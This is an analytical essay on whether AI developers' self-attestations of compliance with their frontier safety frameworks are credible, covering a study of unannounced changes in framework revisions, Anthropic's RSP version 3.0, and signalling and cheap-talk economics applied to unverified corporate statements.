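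A named officer's signature matters because it gives that officer a personal reason to ask for the records before signing. The signer should preferably be someone who does not also run the launch schedule. Under one model arrangement in the EU Code, the executive who monitors risk management must not be responsible for research or product development. But the code does not require that executive to sign the yearly assessment. Each company describes in its own framework how it confirms an update.

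The dates matter because a statement made in December about "our current practices" leaves out whatever happened in October. Under the EU Code, each assessment covers breaches since the last one, which leaves no gap. The OECD lists a single quarter as the reporting period for each report. Anthropic's two reports are listed under the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. If those labels describe the periods covered, neither report covers the three quarters in between.

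A form also needs space for exceptions. If Larkfield can only tick "we comply" or decline to sign, then after one late test it must either sign a false statement or face the embarrassment of not signing. It may well persuade itself that two weeks late is close enough. Letting it report the late test and still renew would make the statement more useful, though less impressive.

Finally, outsiders need to see when a company has failed to renew. Amazon's Hiroshima report of 31 October 2025 was still on the OECD's list in late November 2026, with no sign that its yearly update was overdue. A reader could work this out only by comparing the dates of 60 entries. The OECD could fix this by adding a column showing when each organisation's next report is due and marking those that are late.

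## Can outsiders see what changed between one attestation and the next?

Whether a compliance statement is true depends on the text it refers to. If a company weakens its safety framework every year, it can do less every year and still truthfully attest that it complied.

Suppose Larkfield's framework contains the sentence "We will test each new model before release." In 2026 Larkfield releases three models, tests each one before release and declares that it complied. In 2027 it limits the promise to models "significantly more capable" than its previous best. Only one of that year's three models qualifies, so Larkfield tests one. In 2028 it changes the sentence to "We may test new models before release where appropriate", and tests none. Its declaration of compliance is true in all three years. A rival that extended its promise to cover major updates, then tested every new model but missed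 one update, would have to report a breach.

Something similar happened on a small scale in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed the security half of its ASL-3 safeguards, a package of protections against the misuse and theft of its more capable models. It made the change by revising its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in the same month that it activated the safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until 14 May, when it began to exclude all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines these as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

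Anthropic announced and explained this change, and published a marked-up copy of the text. Even so, the claim "we meet the ASL-3 Security Standard" became easier to make mid-month without any change in its wording.

Anyone reading a renewed attestation needs to know how the text has changed since the last one. Comparing two long documents line by line takes hours, so most readers will rely on the company's own summary of the changes.

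### Measuring what the summaries leave out

Zhu measured how much of the change these summaries reveal. The corpus contains 43 framework files from the twelve developers that published a framework after the Seoul summit, along with nine related documents. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from the seven developers that had published at least two labelled versions.

1. List every commitment in the earlier version. A commitment is any statement in which the company commits itself to a practice, however weakly, from "must" to "may".
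2. Find its counterpart in the later version, and record whether the company kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Then list any new commitments.
3. Decide whether each change is material. It is if it alters the scope, the threshold, who acts, the strength of the obligation, what the company discloses, or the consequence of a result.
4. Read only the company's own account of the revision, and ask whether it would tell a reader that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

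This produced 710 traced commitments. Zhu calls a change "announced" if a reader of the account would learn that the commitment changed and how. A change is "partly announced" if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance of the change, and "silent" if the account does not refer to it at all. The strict silent revision rate counts both silent and partly announced changes, and the lenient rate counts only silent ones.

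Zhu found 21 material changes in Microsoft's February 2026 revision. Microsoft announced three, partly announced five and made 13 silently. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as silent, is 86% (18 of 21), and the lenient rate, which does not, is 62% (13 of 21).

One of the five partly announced changes concerns Microsoft's review cycle. The company had promised to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve, and the new text requires a discussion at least every twelve months. The changelog described this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader would learn that the schedule had changed, but not that Microsoft could now hold half as many reviews. Including the two intervals would have added about six words to the changelog and lowered the strict rate to 17 / 21, or 81%.

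Eight of the twelve pairs came with some account of the revision.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
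| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

Of the 392 material changes, 252 (64%) were silent on the strict reading and 118 (30%) on the lenient one. Zhu leaves the other four pairs out of these rates because they all belong to xAI, which published no account of any revision. Those pairs contain another 88 material changes, and counting them as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

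In all of these cases a patient reader could find both versions and compare them, as Zhu did, so "silent" here does not mean secret. The rates describe what someone would miss by trusting the company's summary.

### Which way the commitments moved

Across all twelve pairs, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them (75%), the company weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments, and counting these as material changes lowers the share to 48%. The lower figure is fairer to a company that rewrites its framework from scratch, because a rewrite can produce both removals and additions. But it gives a new reporting duty the same weight as a removed promise not to release a dangerous model, and neither percentage shows whether a framework became weaker overall.

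Companies were also less forthcoming about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). In its April 2026 revision, Google DeepMind fully announced eight of the ten strengthenings but none of the six weakenings.

This gap almost disappears on the lenient reading, at 33% against 30%. Companies apparently mention weakening a commitment about as often as strengthening one, but they describe the weakening more vaguely. For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research was once progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In September 2025 the company changed this to acceleration "from historical rates", without a number. It said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions of such thresholds.

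Changelogs could be incomplete because the people who write them usually know the themes of the revision and may overlook the smaller changes under each theme. That would not explain why the summaries are less complete about bad news. Zhu thinks a better explanation is that organisations tend to advertise what they add and say less about what they loosen. The study does not infer intent, since the writers may simply be proud of the new measures.

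### How far to trust these figures

Zhu wrote the codebook, decided the disputed cases and had a hypothesis to test. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and carried out the independent checks, and no second person coded the changes. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also one of the companies in the study.

The checks showed good agreement on whether a change was material, but weaker agreement on whether the company had announced it. Two further Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments, and their agreement with Zhu on announcements was 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether a change was "announced" or "partly announced". The models' strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, still close to Zhu's 58%.

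The lenient rate looks less stable than the strict rate. After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate also depends on the counting rules. It falls to 49% if each section of a framework is treated as one unit and counts as announced when any change in it was announced.

The gap between weakenings and strengthenings is based on only eight revisions. Zhu reports a p-value of 0.022, but the test treats every change as independent, even though changes in the same revision share a changelog and probably an author. The gap has the same sign in seven of the eight revisions. If it made no difference whether a change was a weakening or a strengthening, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 7% of the time. This is suggestive, but a few more revisions could easily change the result.

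The main finding depends less on the coding than these details do. Under every version of the coding, roughly half or more of the material changes were not clearly announced in the companies' summaries.

### Promises that are hard to break

Even a reader who knows the current text may be unable to judge whether a company has followed it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. Their 65 weighted criteria cover how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks, and are based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

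Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice found anywhere among its peers would have scored 54%.

Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard, so the scores can't be read like exam marks. They measure what the frameworks promise, not what the companies do. The scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. But the team published a reason for each of its 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can point to the one it thinks is wrong.

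Firm commitments scored higher than discretionary ones because it is easier to show that a company has broken them. Google DeepMind once wrote that a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" through attacks by its own testers and revised threat models. In its next framework, it wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". An investigator with access to the files could have identified a breach of the earlier commitment by finding a safety case that nobody had updated. That would not be enough under the new wording, because Google DeepMind could comply without updating any safety case if nobody there had deemed an update necessary.

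Vague standards have a similar effect. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could verify. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining what would qualify. Other promises depend on what competitors release. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so a rival's release could move a Meta model out of scope without any change to the model or the text.

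Companies have decent reasons for this flexibility. Nobody knows exactly which tests or safeguards will work for models that do not exist yet, and a company that commits too precisely may have to follow a bad procedure. But flexible wording also makes compliance easy to attest, and a company can introduce it by replacing "will" with "may". Readers can easily miss that change, even though it can make the commitment almost impossible to break.

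### Anthropic's version 3.0

In February 2026 Anthropic completely rewrote its framework as version 3.0. The change that drew the most attention was dropping its commitment to pause on its own if safeguards fell behind.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic would monitor each new model during training. If the model became at least as capable as one that required ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause training until it had that security in place. If it could not adequately protect an existing model even with temporary measures, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. Anthropic expected to need these stronger steps rarely.

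Stelling and colleagues point out that the old commitment already had a marginal-risk clause, which allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones.

Version 3.0 makes competitors central. In an appendix, Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

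- Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until it matches their overall level of protection.

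Anthropic's appendix on competitors does not require a delay in a close race against at least one careless competitor. Many people would most want a pause in that situation, but Anthropic thinks pausing alone would do the least good there. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still lists the appendix in its contents.

The new commitment will also be harder for outsiders to check. The old trigger compared the measured capabilities of two models, though Anthropic did the measuring. The new one depends on what Anthropic believes about its competitors' unreleased models and safeguards. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, and will have to use its best judgement.

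#### The reasons and the replies

Anthropic's main argument is that pausing is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic added three practical reasons. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Third, some safeguards planned for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND had described security against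 the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

Anthropic replaced the old commitments with promises to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, grade itself on them, and report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information.

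*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, welcomes the roadmap and risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also warns that other companies may use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it considers honesty about constraints better than commitments that a company will not follow.

Stelling and colleagues describe in general terms how one company's lower standard becomes part of the baseline for the rest when companies measure their risk against each other's. Six weeks after Anthropic's revision, Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Nothing in the public record shows that Anthropic's decision influenced Meta's, and Meta may have planned the change much earlier.

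GovAI's last point is persuasive, because a promise to pause that Anthropic expected to abandon would have misled everyone who relied on it. But Anthropic could have been honest about its constraints and also listed everything it was changing.

#### What a reader of the announcement would learn

Of the 86 material changes that Zhu found in version 3.0, 28 were announced, 31 partly announced and 27 silent. Zhu counts the end of the unilateral pause as announced because Anthropic explained at length why it was moving to "more realistic unilateral commitments". This is generous, since Anthropic's announcement post does not use the word "pause". Zhu also counts the end of the commitment to delete weights as announced, based on the same general passage, although the post does not mention deletion. If these two changes were not counted as announced, the strict rate for this revision (the share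 of changes not fully announced) would be above 67%.

Other changes are even harder to find because the announcement does not mention them. Version 2.2 committed Anthropic to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but did not yet have a threshold. The list's only entry was the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated cyberattacks. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment and has no cyber threshold in its main table. Anthropic's plans for security audits moved to its Frontier Compliance Framework in a looser form.

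In version 3.0, Anthropic also committed to recording the differences from the previous version in the changelog. The changelog entry for version 3.0 has two sentences, one calling the update "a comprehensive rewrite" and one linking to the announcement. For version 2.0, Anthropic had listed eleven changes with reasons. It has published marked-up copies for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would have been almost unreadable, which made an itemised list more necessary.

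### When revision reflects learning

Companies can reasonably reply that a framework that never changed would be worse. For example, Anthropic used to repeat its full set of tests after every three months of accumulated improvements. According to its changelog for version 2.0, it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one left teams too little time to make the tests better. Zhu's method would count this as a weakening, but it may well have improved safety.

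A company can defend a change as learning most convincingly when it reports what it found. Anthropic's explanation for the six-month interval is specific enough for an outside tester to agree or disagree with. Google DeepMind's change from "2x" to "historical rates" is much harder to defend as learning unless the company explains what was wrong with the number.

Outsiders have good reason to be suspicious if a company loosens a commitment just before that commitment would have delayed a launch. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the RSP before reaching the higher capability levels. That timing counts in its favour, but it also means nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have paused.

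What a company has learned can justify changing a commitment, but it doesn't justify giving an incomplete account of the change. A company that has discovered a flaw in its old commitment has a good reason to give, and can explain it in a sentence or two.

### Four ways to show a revision

Companies can explain a revision in four main ways. Current rules call for the two least informative, a justification in California and a changelog under the EU Code.

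| Method | What readers learn | What they can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justification | Why the company revised the text | Most of the individual changes |
| Changelog | The main themes, sometimes with a direction | Smaller changes under each theme |
| Itemised list | Each change the company considers material, and its direction | Changes the company considers immaterial |
| Marked-up text | Every edit | Which edits matter, and sometimes their direction |

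A longer explanation doesn't seem to help much. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long by Zhu's count, yet it left 58 of 86 changes without a clear announcement. Changelogs with separate items did slightly better than prose accounts, with strict rates of 61% and 70% respectively, but with only eight revisions the difference could easily be chance. Many changelog items describe several changes at once, so the changelogs that contain them are not itemised lists in the sense of the table.

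A marked-up copy shows every edit, but readers have to separate the material changes from the minor ones. Zhu traced the next Anthropic revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, for which the company did publish a marked-up copy. Of its 15 marked passages, six were minor edits, such as the date, and the other nine produced five material changes. Without the marked-up copy, two of the five would have been silent on the strict reading. With it, readers could see that those two commitments had changed, but they had to work out the direction themselves.

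Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. This is sensible, and would work best alongside a marked-up copy. Readers could use the list to find the changes and the copy to catch any that the list omits. Meta's entry on high-risk models is a good template because it gives the old rule and the new one in a single line.

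Companies also need to keep their old versions online. Anyone with two versions of a framework can mark up the differences in minutes with ordinary software, but not if one version has disappeared. The changelog of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is still online, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the first three versions from the site that hosts it, so readers could see which changes Anthropic reported but could not check them.

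A version number is not always enough to identify the text. By late March 2025, Meta had replaced its framework file without changing the version number, 1.1. The new file no longer covered models that merely matched the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. An attestation to "version 1.1" could therefore refer to either of two promises, unless it also included the file's date.

None of these remedies solves the problem of Larkfield's three true statements unless the attestation itself mentions the change. Larkfield could fix this by reporting its conduct against both last year's text and this year's. Its 2027 statement would then read: "We complied with our 2027 framework. Under the 2026 wording, we would have missed two of three required tests." Larkfield already knows which models it released without testing, so adding the second sentence would take almost no extra work. Its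 lawyers would probably want to remove that sentence, however.

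## What does a company's own statement prove if nobody checks it?

Even a complete statement from Larkfield, with test dates, exceptions and the version of the commitment it refers to, could be false. A reader who can't see the test records has to judge how likely Larkfield would have been to publish the same statement if it had broken its promise. The statement proves almost nothing if Larkfield would almost certainly have published it anyway.

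### How far an attestation should move a reader

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the rule for using it:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds a reader gives the claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Odds of one to one equal a probability of 50%.

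Suppose 100 companies have signed a code and 50 of them comply. Of the compliant companies, 98% would attest that they comply. So would 90% of the others, because the statement earns some goodwill and nobody will check it. That makes 49 true attestations and 45 false ones. A reader who sees one of these 94 attestations, and knows nothing else about the company, should be about 52% confident that it is true, up from 50% before seeing it. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.90, or about 1.09, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the attestation provided no evidence.

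Now suppose that a false statement carries a legal risk, and that only 30% of the non-compliant companies would take it. There are still 49 true attestations but only 15 false ones, so the reader should be about 77% confident that a company that attests is compliant. The likelihood ratio has risen to about 3.3, although the wording of the statement is the same.

The result also depends on what the reader believed beforehand.

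| Belief in compliance beforehand | After an attestation, no legal risk | After an attestation, legal risk | After a refusal, no legal risk | After a refusal, legal risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 21% | 45% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 52% | 77% | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 81% | 93% | 44% | 10% |

If an attestation raises a reader's confidence that a company is compliant from 80% to 81%, nearly all of that confidence came from something else. Readers can miss this if they confuse "98% of compliant companies attest" with "98% of companies that attest are compliant", a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a suspect's blood matches blood from a crime scene, and an unconnected person would have a 5% chance of matching. If there was a 1% chance before the test that the blood was the suspect's, the match raises it to about 17%, not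 95%.

These attestation rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A reader has to estimate them from what a company would gain and risk by making a false statement.

### What a refusal reveals

In the example without legal risk, six of the 100 companies refuse to attest, and five of those six are non-compliant. A refusal therefore lowers the reader's belief that a company is compliant from 50% to 17%, whereas an attestation raises it by only two points. An attestation is weak evidence because nearly every company makes one, compliant or not. Refusals are stronger evidence but rare, so in 94 cases out of 100 the reader has only an attestation to go on.

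The five-to-one figure assumes that compliant companies hardly ever have a reason to refuse. Meta gave two reasons when it refused to sign the EU Code in July 2025. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the company objected to legal uncertainties for developers. Meta also complained that some measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (Bloomberg Law, 2025). A developer with excellent safety practices could object on both grounds.

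If objections like these lead a further 15% of both compliant and noncompliant companies to refuse, the refusal rates become 17% and 25%. A refusal would then lower the estimated probability that a company complies from 50% to only about 40%.

Meta's explanation is also a company's own statement, and a developer that just wanted to avoid the work might have given the same one. OpenAI, by contrast, considered the code a workable way to meet EU rules, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Mistral signed the code even though it had recently joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the AI Act, so a company's view of the law evidently does not determine whether it signs.

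The timing also weakens any inference about Meta's conduct. The duties behind the code did not apply until 2 August 2025, so in July Meta could not have been hiding a breach of them. The European Commission may also question non-signatories more closely, which gives a company with something to hide some reason to sign.

A failure to renew can reveal more than a refusal to sign in the first place. If Larkfield has signed the same text twice, it evidently found the wording acceptable, so a long-standing legal objection is unlikely to explain why it stops. It may have forgotten, or new lawyers may have taken a stricter view. The officer who had to sign may also have asked for the test records and found them unsatisfactory. But if the drafters have just revised the text, a company that fails to renew may be in much the same position as Meta was.

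### Ten statements from one motive

When a company attests every year for ten years, the likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if each statement is independent of the others. If they were, ten ratios of 1.09 would multiply to about 2.4, which would raise a 50% belief to about 70%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a British trial in which the same assumption did great harm. Sally Clark's two infant sons died in 1996 and 1998. A paediatrician testified that the chance of one such death from natural causes in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543, then multiplied that figure by itself to get about 1 in 73 million for both. This treated the deaths as independent, but genetic or environmental factors can make two such deaths in one family much more likely. Clark was convicted of murder, and the verdict was later overturned on appeal.

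A company also tends to make each attestation for the same reasons. If Larkfield made a false statement in its first year because customers liked it and nobody checked, it has the same reasons to make one in its second. Once it has made the first statement, it will almost certainly make the second whether or not it is true, so the second has a likelihood ratio close to 1. After ten years a reader's belief should still be about 52%.

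Legal risk doesn't remove this problem. If the 30% of non-compliant companies that attest are the boldest ones, the first round filters out all the cautious ones, so later rounds add no evidence and belief in compliance stays at 77%. If each non-compliant company instead decided afresh every year, with a 30% chance of attesting, five statements in a row would raise that belief above 99%. The truth presumably lies between these figures, and much nearer 77% as long as the same executives decide for the same reasons.

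A repeated statement can be more informative when a new officer signs it. Suppose half of new officers would refuse to sign a false statement, while 98% would sign a true one. The first statement a new officer signs then has a likelihood ratio of 1.96, which raises the probability that it is true from 52% to 68%. This works only if the officer looks at the records before signing.

Repeating a statement is stronger evidence that it is true when new facts have made a lie riskier. If a former employee has described Larkfield's test schedule to a journalist since the company first gave the date, Larkfield takes a greater risk by repeating a false date, so its decision to repeat the date is better evidence that the date is right.

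Larkfield's admission that one test was late is very believable, because the company gains nothing by inventing a late test. The admission is weaker evidence that all the other tests were on time, since a company with five late tests could admit to one to look candid.

### When words alone are enough

Whether a company would make a false statement depends on its incentives. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) calls talk "cheap" when it causes the speaker no direct loss, but such talk can still be informative. In the paper's example, a worker, Sally, knows her own ability and a company, Rayco, does not. Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one. If Sally would be happiest in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie and Rayco can ask her. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, Rayco learns nothing from her answer.

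Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed cases where a speaker wants to exaggerate, but only somewhat. They found that the speaker can credibly say which of several ranges the truth lies in, though not exactly where. The ranges can be narrower when the speaker's and listener's interests are closer.

Suppose a developer knows how thorough its tests are on a scale from 0 to 100, and a reader initially considers every score equally likely. The developer wants the reader to believe the score is 10 points higher than it is. The developer can credibly choose between two vague words, but it can't credibly state an exact number, because if the reader subtracted 10 points to correct for the exaggeration, the developer would add 20.

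- Readers take "weak" to mean a score from 0 to 30, which averages 15, and "strong" to mean 30 to 100, which averages 65.
- A developer with a true score of 30 wants readers to believe 40. Both averages are 25 points away from 40, so it has no preference between the words.
- A developer below 30 prefers "weak", since "strong" would exaggerate more than it wants. A developer above 30 prefers "strong".

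Both words are therefore believable. If the developer wants to exaggerate by 25 points or more, even these two words stop being believable, because every developer would choose the more flattering one.

An AI company attesting to its own compliance usually wants customers, regulators and the public to believe that it complies, whether or not it does. Its interests match its audience's in a few narrower cases. For example, a company might honestly tell a hospital group that it has not tested a model for medical use, because a failure there would hurt them both.

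Farrell and Rabin also note that people lie less than this theory predicts, and that some subjects in experiments tell the truth even when they would gain by lying. That is one reason to assume that 90% of non-compliant companies, rather than all of them, would attest. But lawyers and communications staff edit corporate statements, so one employee's dislike of lying may not keep a false claim out of the final version.

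### Signals that cost more to fake

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can learn anything when applicants have little incentive to be truthful. He answered that applicants can take a step that requires money or effort, if less able applicants would have to spend more of it.

Michael Spence's "Job Market Signaling" describes two groups of workers, one worth 1 to an employer and the other worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers would net only 0.5 by getting the education, so they take the wage of 1 without it. The more productive workers net 1.25 with the education, so they get it. The employer can then tell the two groups apart, even though education doesn't make anyone more productive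 in this example. Any threshold between 1 and 2 units would work.

Signing an attestation doesn't distinguish a company that kept its promises from one that broke them, because the form takes a lawyer the same few hours either way. A long, polished safety report costs much more to produce, but the cost is about the same for both companies.

Unlike making a statement, opening test records can cost a developer more if it has something to hide. Suppose a compliant developer would spend $50,000 in staff time, while a developer with something to hide would have to forge the records or reveal its breaches, at an expected cost of $2 million. If a customer offers a $500,000 contract to any developer that opens its records, only the compliant one will accept. But the customer has then checked the claim, so the developer is no longer relying on its word alone.

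### When silence gives a company away

If claims are easy to verify, a company may reveal everything even if nothing requires it to. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of apples. Each closed box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. The seller may say nothing or be vague, but cannot lie, because the buyer will open the box later and can hold the seller to a guarantee.

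If a box is labelled "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. A box with no label presumably contains none. Every seller with any apples therefore does best by stating the exact number. Economists call this unravelling, because once the sellers with more apples disclose their numbers, the others can't hide that they have fewer.

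In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. The result holds only if the salesman cannot misreport the data and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding some of it.

AI safety attestations meet these conditions only in part. *Signaling Games* (2007) explains that in a game with verifiable information, each type of sender has a signal that no other type can send. A dated test record could be such a signal if outsiders could authenticate it. The sentence "we tested every model before release" is not such a signal, because any company can write it. Many safety claims are also too vague to verify even with full access. Grossman gives the comparable example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer specialist in the world when nobody has agreed what "best" means.

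Outsiders often can't tell whether a company is withholding anything. A company that publishes nothing may still have kept its word, so always treating silence as an admission that it didn't would be unfair to some careful companies. A standard form with a box for each model's test date would help, because an empty box would show readers that the company hadn't given a date.

A long report can contain more facts than a reader can take in. Milgrom also considers a buyer with this problem. The salesman reports only his most favourable facts, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst of those. If Larkfield ran 20 tests and its summary describes three, a reader should assume that the other 17 went no better than the least impressive of the three, but can do so only if they know that there were 20.

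Where quality is too costly to verify, Grossman suggests a guarantee against a visible result. Buyers can't easily judge how well a car was built, but they can see when it breaks down, and a manufacturer of bad cars would lose money by covering breakdowns. Larkfield could similarly promise customers a refund if it turned out to have released a model before finishing the tests. A guarantee would work less well for the severe harms safety frameworks address. Those harms may be so rare that even a careless company expects never to pay for one, and so large that it couldn't cover the damage if one occurred.

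### When a false statement pays

Most real statements can be faked, but only at some risk or expense. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies such cases, in which a liar may later be checked and penalized, or must spend money manipulating the figures. Claims become more truthful as the penalty or expense rises, but almost everyone still exaggerates somewhat, and those with the best or nearly the best results all make the same top claims.

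Readers in this model expect exaggeration and correct for it, so they are not systematically fooled, but their correction hurts honest companies. If everyone else describes mediocre testing as "rigorous", a company that accurately calls its own testing "adequate" will look worse than it is.

A simple condition shows when a penalty is enough to deter a false statement. For a company that cares only about its expected profit, lying does not pay if

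chance of detection × penalty > gain from the false statement

If a company has a 10% chance of being caught making a false statement and the penalty is $1 million, the expected penalty is $100,000. That deters a company that would gain $80,000 from the statement but not one that would gain $5 million. At the same chance of detection, deterring the second company would take a penalty of more than $50 million. The calculation must also include the chance that a detected false statement leads to a penalty. If investigators can prove only half of the false statements they discover, the $1 million penalty deters gains of up to $50,000.

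The earlier example assumed that legal risk cuts the share of non-compliant companies that attest from 90% to 30%, which means it deters two in three of those willing to lie. If the expected penalty is $100,000, this happens only if two in three stood to gain less than $100,000 by lying. That is believable for small suppliers, but much less so for a developer whose launch brings in millions of dollars a week.

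A company caught lying can lose business as well as pay a fine. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) discusses the long-standing idea that reputations and brand names give companies a reason to keep their promises even when no outsider enforces them. If exposure would also cost Larkfield $30 million in lost business, its total loss would be $31 million, and a 10% chance of detection would deter it from lying for any gain below $3.1 million. Reputation is probably a stronger motive for AI companies than for Spence's job applicants, who are rarely in the market and so have little reason to build a reputation for honesty. But customers can't punish a lie they never hear about, so reputation, like a fine, deters lying only if the lie might be detected.

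Staff can raise the chance of detection considerably. If ten employees know the statement is false, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 40%. Including the 10% chance of outside detection raises the total to about 46%.

| What the company faces | Chance of detection | Cost if caught | Gains deterred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine only | 10% | $1 million | Up to $100,000 |
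| Fine, and staff who may report | 46% | $1 million | Up to about $460,000 |
| Fine and lost business | 10% | $31 million | Up to $3.1 million |
| All of these | 46% | $31 million | Up to about $14 million |

It is again generous to assume that the ten employees decide independently whether to speak up. If they all hold valuable shares in Larkfield, or have all watched it dismiss a colleague who complained, they may all stay silent for the same reason.

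Possible lawsuits add to the expected cost of a false statement, but they deter less because they come later. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a $1 million judgment five years from now is equivalent to about $620,000 today. The executive who approved the statement may also have left the company by then.

A non-compliant company can avoid a penalty for false statements by saying nothing or by saying something vague. If it does, the remaining attestations become more credible, but the company's models are no safer than before.

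### Is an unchecked attestation worth having?

An unchecked attestation can do harm if readers trust it too much. A customer who sees that Larkfield has attested may decide not to ask for the October test report. Grossman describes a wider version of this problem, which economists call the lemons problem. If buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, both sell at the same price. A developer that spends three weeks on tests then can't charge more than a rival that only claims to have run them, so it has less reason to keep testing.

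Supporters can accept all this and still defend self-attestation. Their strongest argument is that a signed statement makes someone responsible, puts a claim on record that others can later show to be false, and gives the company a reason to check its own conduct.

A signature makes someone responsible only if the signer has the authority to see the records and withhold the statement. A statement like "Larkfield complies" names nobody, and even a named officer may rely on assurances from five team leaders, each of whom relied on someone else. If the statement proves false, all of them can truthfully say they believed what they were told. Requiring the officer to list the records they examined would make that excuse harder to use.

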